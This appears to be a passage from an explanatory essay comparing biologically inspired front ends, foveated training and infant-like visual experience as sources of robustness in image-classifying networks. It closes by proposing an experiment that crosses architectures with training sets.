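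The first step shows how structure can replace experience. If $I$ is the brightness of a pixel and $\bar I$ the average brightness around it, local contrast is

$$c=\frac{I-\bar I}{\bar I}$$

When the light in a room dims by half, $I$ and $\bar I$ both halve and $c$ stays the same. A network with this step tolerates uniform changes in lighting from the start, while a network without it has to learn this tolerance from pictures taken in different light.

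Piper and colleagues trained each kind of network four times on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tested it on 75 combinations of corruption type and strength. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with the same network without a front end.

| Front end | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | +10.3% | +2.8% |
| Retina and thalamus only | +12.7% | +13.7% |
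| All three | +18.1% | +20.7% |

These are relative gains, so an increase of 18% would raise accuracy from 25% to 29.5%. The combined front end kept about 96% of the original network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. The V1 part helped ResNet-18 much more than VGG-16, so its effect depended on the rest of the network. Piper and colleagues did not test attacks, so the extension is evidence only about corruptions.

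In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) tested another change modelled on the eye, this time against attacks. One version of their network sampled each picture densely around one point and more sparsely further out, as the retina does. A second version processed crops of several sizes around the same point. Both averaged their answers over five such points. Their accuracy under attack was between 0% and 30% higher than that of the best ordinary network trained on the same pictures, for perturbations up to 0.02 (about 5/255).

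The retinal version was also 1.6 points more accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures than the best baseline, while the multi-crop version was about 5 points less accurate. Neither matched adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell to almost zero at a perturbation budget of 0.05. Most of the attacks used only five steps, but the improvement was about the same with 20.

### Between eye and experience

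Human vision is sharp at the centre and blurred further out, which is partly a feature of the eye's structure and partly of the experience the brain receives. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) suggest that people become robust because they constantly see most of the world in low quality at the edges of their vision.

Their method, R-Blur, picks a fixation point in a picture, then adds noise, blur and a loss of colour. The blur grows with distance from the fixation point. Its width is

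$$\sigma=0.05\,W\,(1-D)$$

where $W$ is the width of the visual field and $D$ the estimated sharpness of vision at that pixel, between 0 and 1. If the field is as wide as a standard image of 224 pixels, the blur reaches about 11 pixels where $D$ is close to zero. That is slightly more than the newborn blur at the start of Lu and colleagues' diet, but here it occurs at the edge of every picture and never goes away.

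On perturbed pictures, networks trained with R-Blur were 12 to 25 points more accurate than ordinary ResNets. Under attack, they were up to 15 points more accurate than networks with the V1 front end and up to 33 points more accurate than networks with a retina-like resampling of the picture. Shah and Raj used 25 steps of a strong white-box attack and guarded against the misleading gradients that noise can cause. A network trained adversarially at a budget of 0.008, about 2/255, was more robust to attacks than R-Blur, but R-Blur did up to 7 points better on corruptions.

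R-Blur processes images during testing as well as training, so its results don't show whether training on blurred images is what helps. The network receives each test image from five fixation points, chosen by a model that predicts where people look. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, tested their networks on sharp images. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one network with R-Blur and test it without, and do the reverse with another. If the first stayed robust, training on blurred images would have helped; otherwise, the protection would come from imitating the eye during testing.

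### Evolution and infancy

The experiments with front ends suggest a broader objection to the experience hypothesis, which is that a child's lifetime experience is only part of the data behind human vision. The argument begins with the largely undisputed claim that genes fix some of the visual system's structure before the eyes open. Even Pandey and colleagues, who argue for learning, describe newborn visual systems as layered and organised like a map of the retina.

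It also claims that natural selection built information about the visual world into this structure. But the human genome can hold only about 6 billion bits, since it has about 3 billion letters that can each carry two bits. Even if the whole genome described only the 100 trillion connections that Orhan estimates the brain uses for vision, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 of them. Genes can therefore pass on general rules, such as applying the same processing across the whole image, but not a finished set of connection strengths.

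The argument then holds only if inherited structure improves robustness. The experiments with front ends show that it can in networks, though the gains on corruptions were modest, and the gains under attack were small or disappeared at the usual perturbation budgets. Huber and colleagues found that children were robust by about age five, after seeing far fewer images than the most robust networks. This is consistent with inherited structure improving robustness, but equally consistent with fast learning.

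If all three claims hold, a network that starts from random weights and receives a child's images is missing something the child had from birth. But the comparison is less unequal than it sounds, because researchers have spent decades selecting architectures and training methods that do well on image tests, and a ResNet already reflects that selection.

Another view treats infancy as a long pretraining phase, like a network's label-free training before it learns a specific task. For months, human infants see a great deal but can do little with what they see. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* uses the scans of two-month-olds mentioned earlier to investigate how far this learning had gone. It compares the infants' responses to 36 pictures with those of an AlexNet before and after training. Even if the responses matched only the trained network, that would not settle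 where the categories came from, because an infant's brain also matures during the first two months.

The line between inheritance and experience is also unclear. Before birth, the retina produces waves of activity without light. Pandey and colleagues speculate that this activity could train a general learning system into the map-like organisation of a convolutional network. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) takes up the idea. Such activity would be training data, but because it would come from the body rather than the world, it falls outside visual experience as the hypothesis defines it. A network could still receive it before its first picture.

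### A decisive comparison

No experiment has yet crossed several architectures with several kinds of visual experience and then attacked all the networks in the same way. Such an experiment would give each combination a robustness score $R_{ad}$, for architecture $a$ and training images $d$, which researchers could divide into parts:

$$R_{ad}=\mu+\alpha_a+\beta_d+\gamma_{ad}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ the effect of the architecture, $\beta_d$ the effect of the training images, and $\gamma_{ad}$ the effect specific to their combination. The experience hypothesis predicts large differences in $\beta$ and small ones in $\alpha$.

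For example, suppose a ResNet classifies 20% of attacked images correctly after training on photographs and 30% after training on infant video, while a transformer scores 22% and 32%. Changing the training images then adds 10 points, while changing the architecture adds only 2. If a V1 front end raised both of the ResNet's scores by 15 points, architecture would matter more than the training images. If infant video helped only the network with the front end, the benefit would come from the combination of the two.

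The architectures could include a ResNet, a vision transformer, a network with feedback and a ResNet with the V1 front end. The training sets could be infant headcam video, the same video with its blur, contrast and colour changed in stages, adult headcam video, and varied photographs. Each set would have the same number of distinct images and presentations. All the networks would use the same learning objective, as far as possible, and the same labelled pictures for the probe, none of which would come from the training sets.

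The tests would have to measure robustness to natural changes and to attacks separately. For natural changes, researchers could use corruptions and new photographs. For attacks, they would need white-box methods with enough steps, run at several budgets from 0.25/255 to 4/255 of the pixel range. If a network contains noise, the attack would need to average gradients over it. Researchers should also report the smallest perturbation that fools each network. An adversarially trained version of each architecture would show how robust that architecture can become.

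Training each of the four architectures three times on each of the four training sets would produce 48 networks, not counting the adversarially trained ones. That is fewer than the 78 Orhan trained for his 2023 scaling study.
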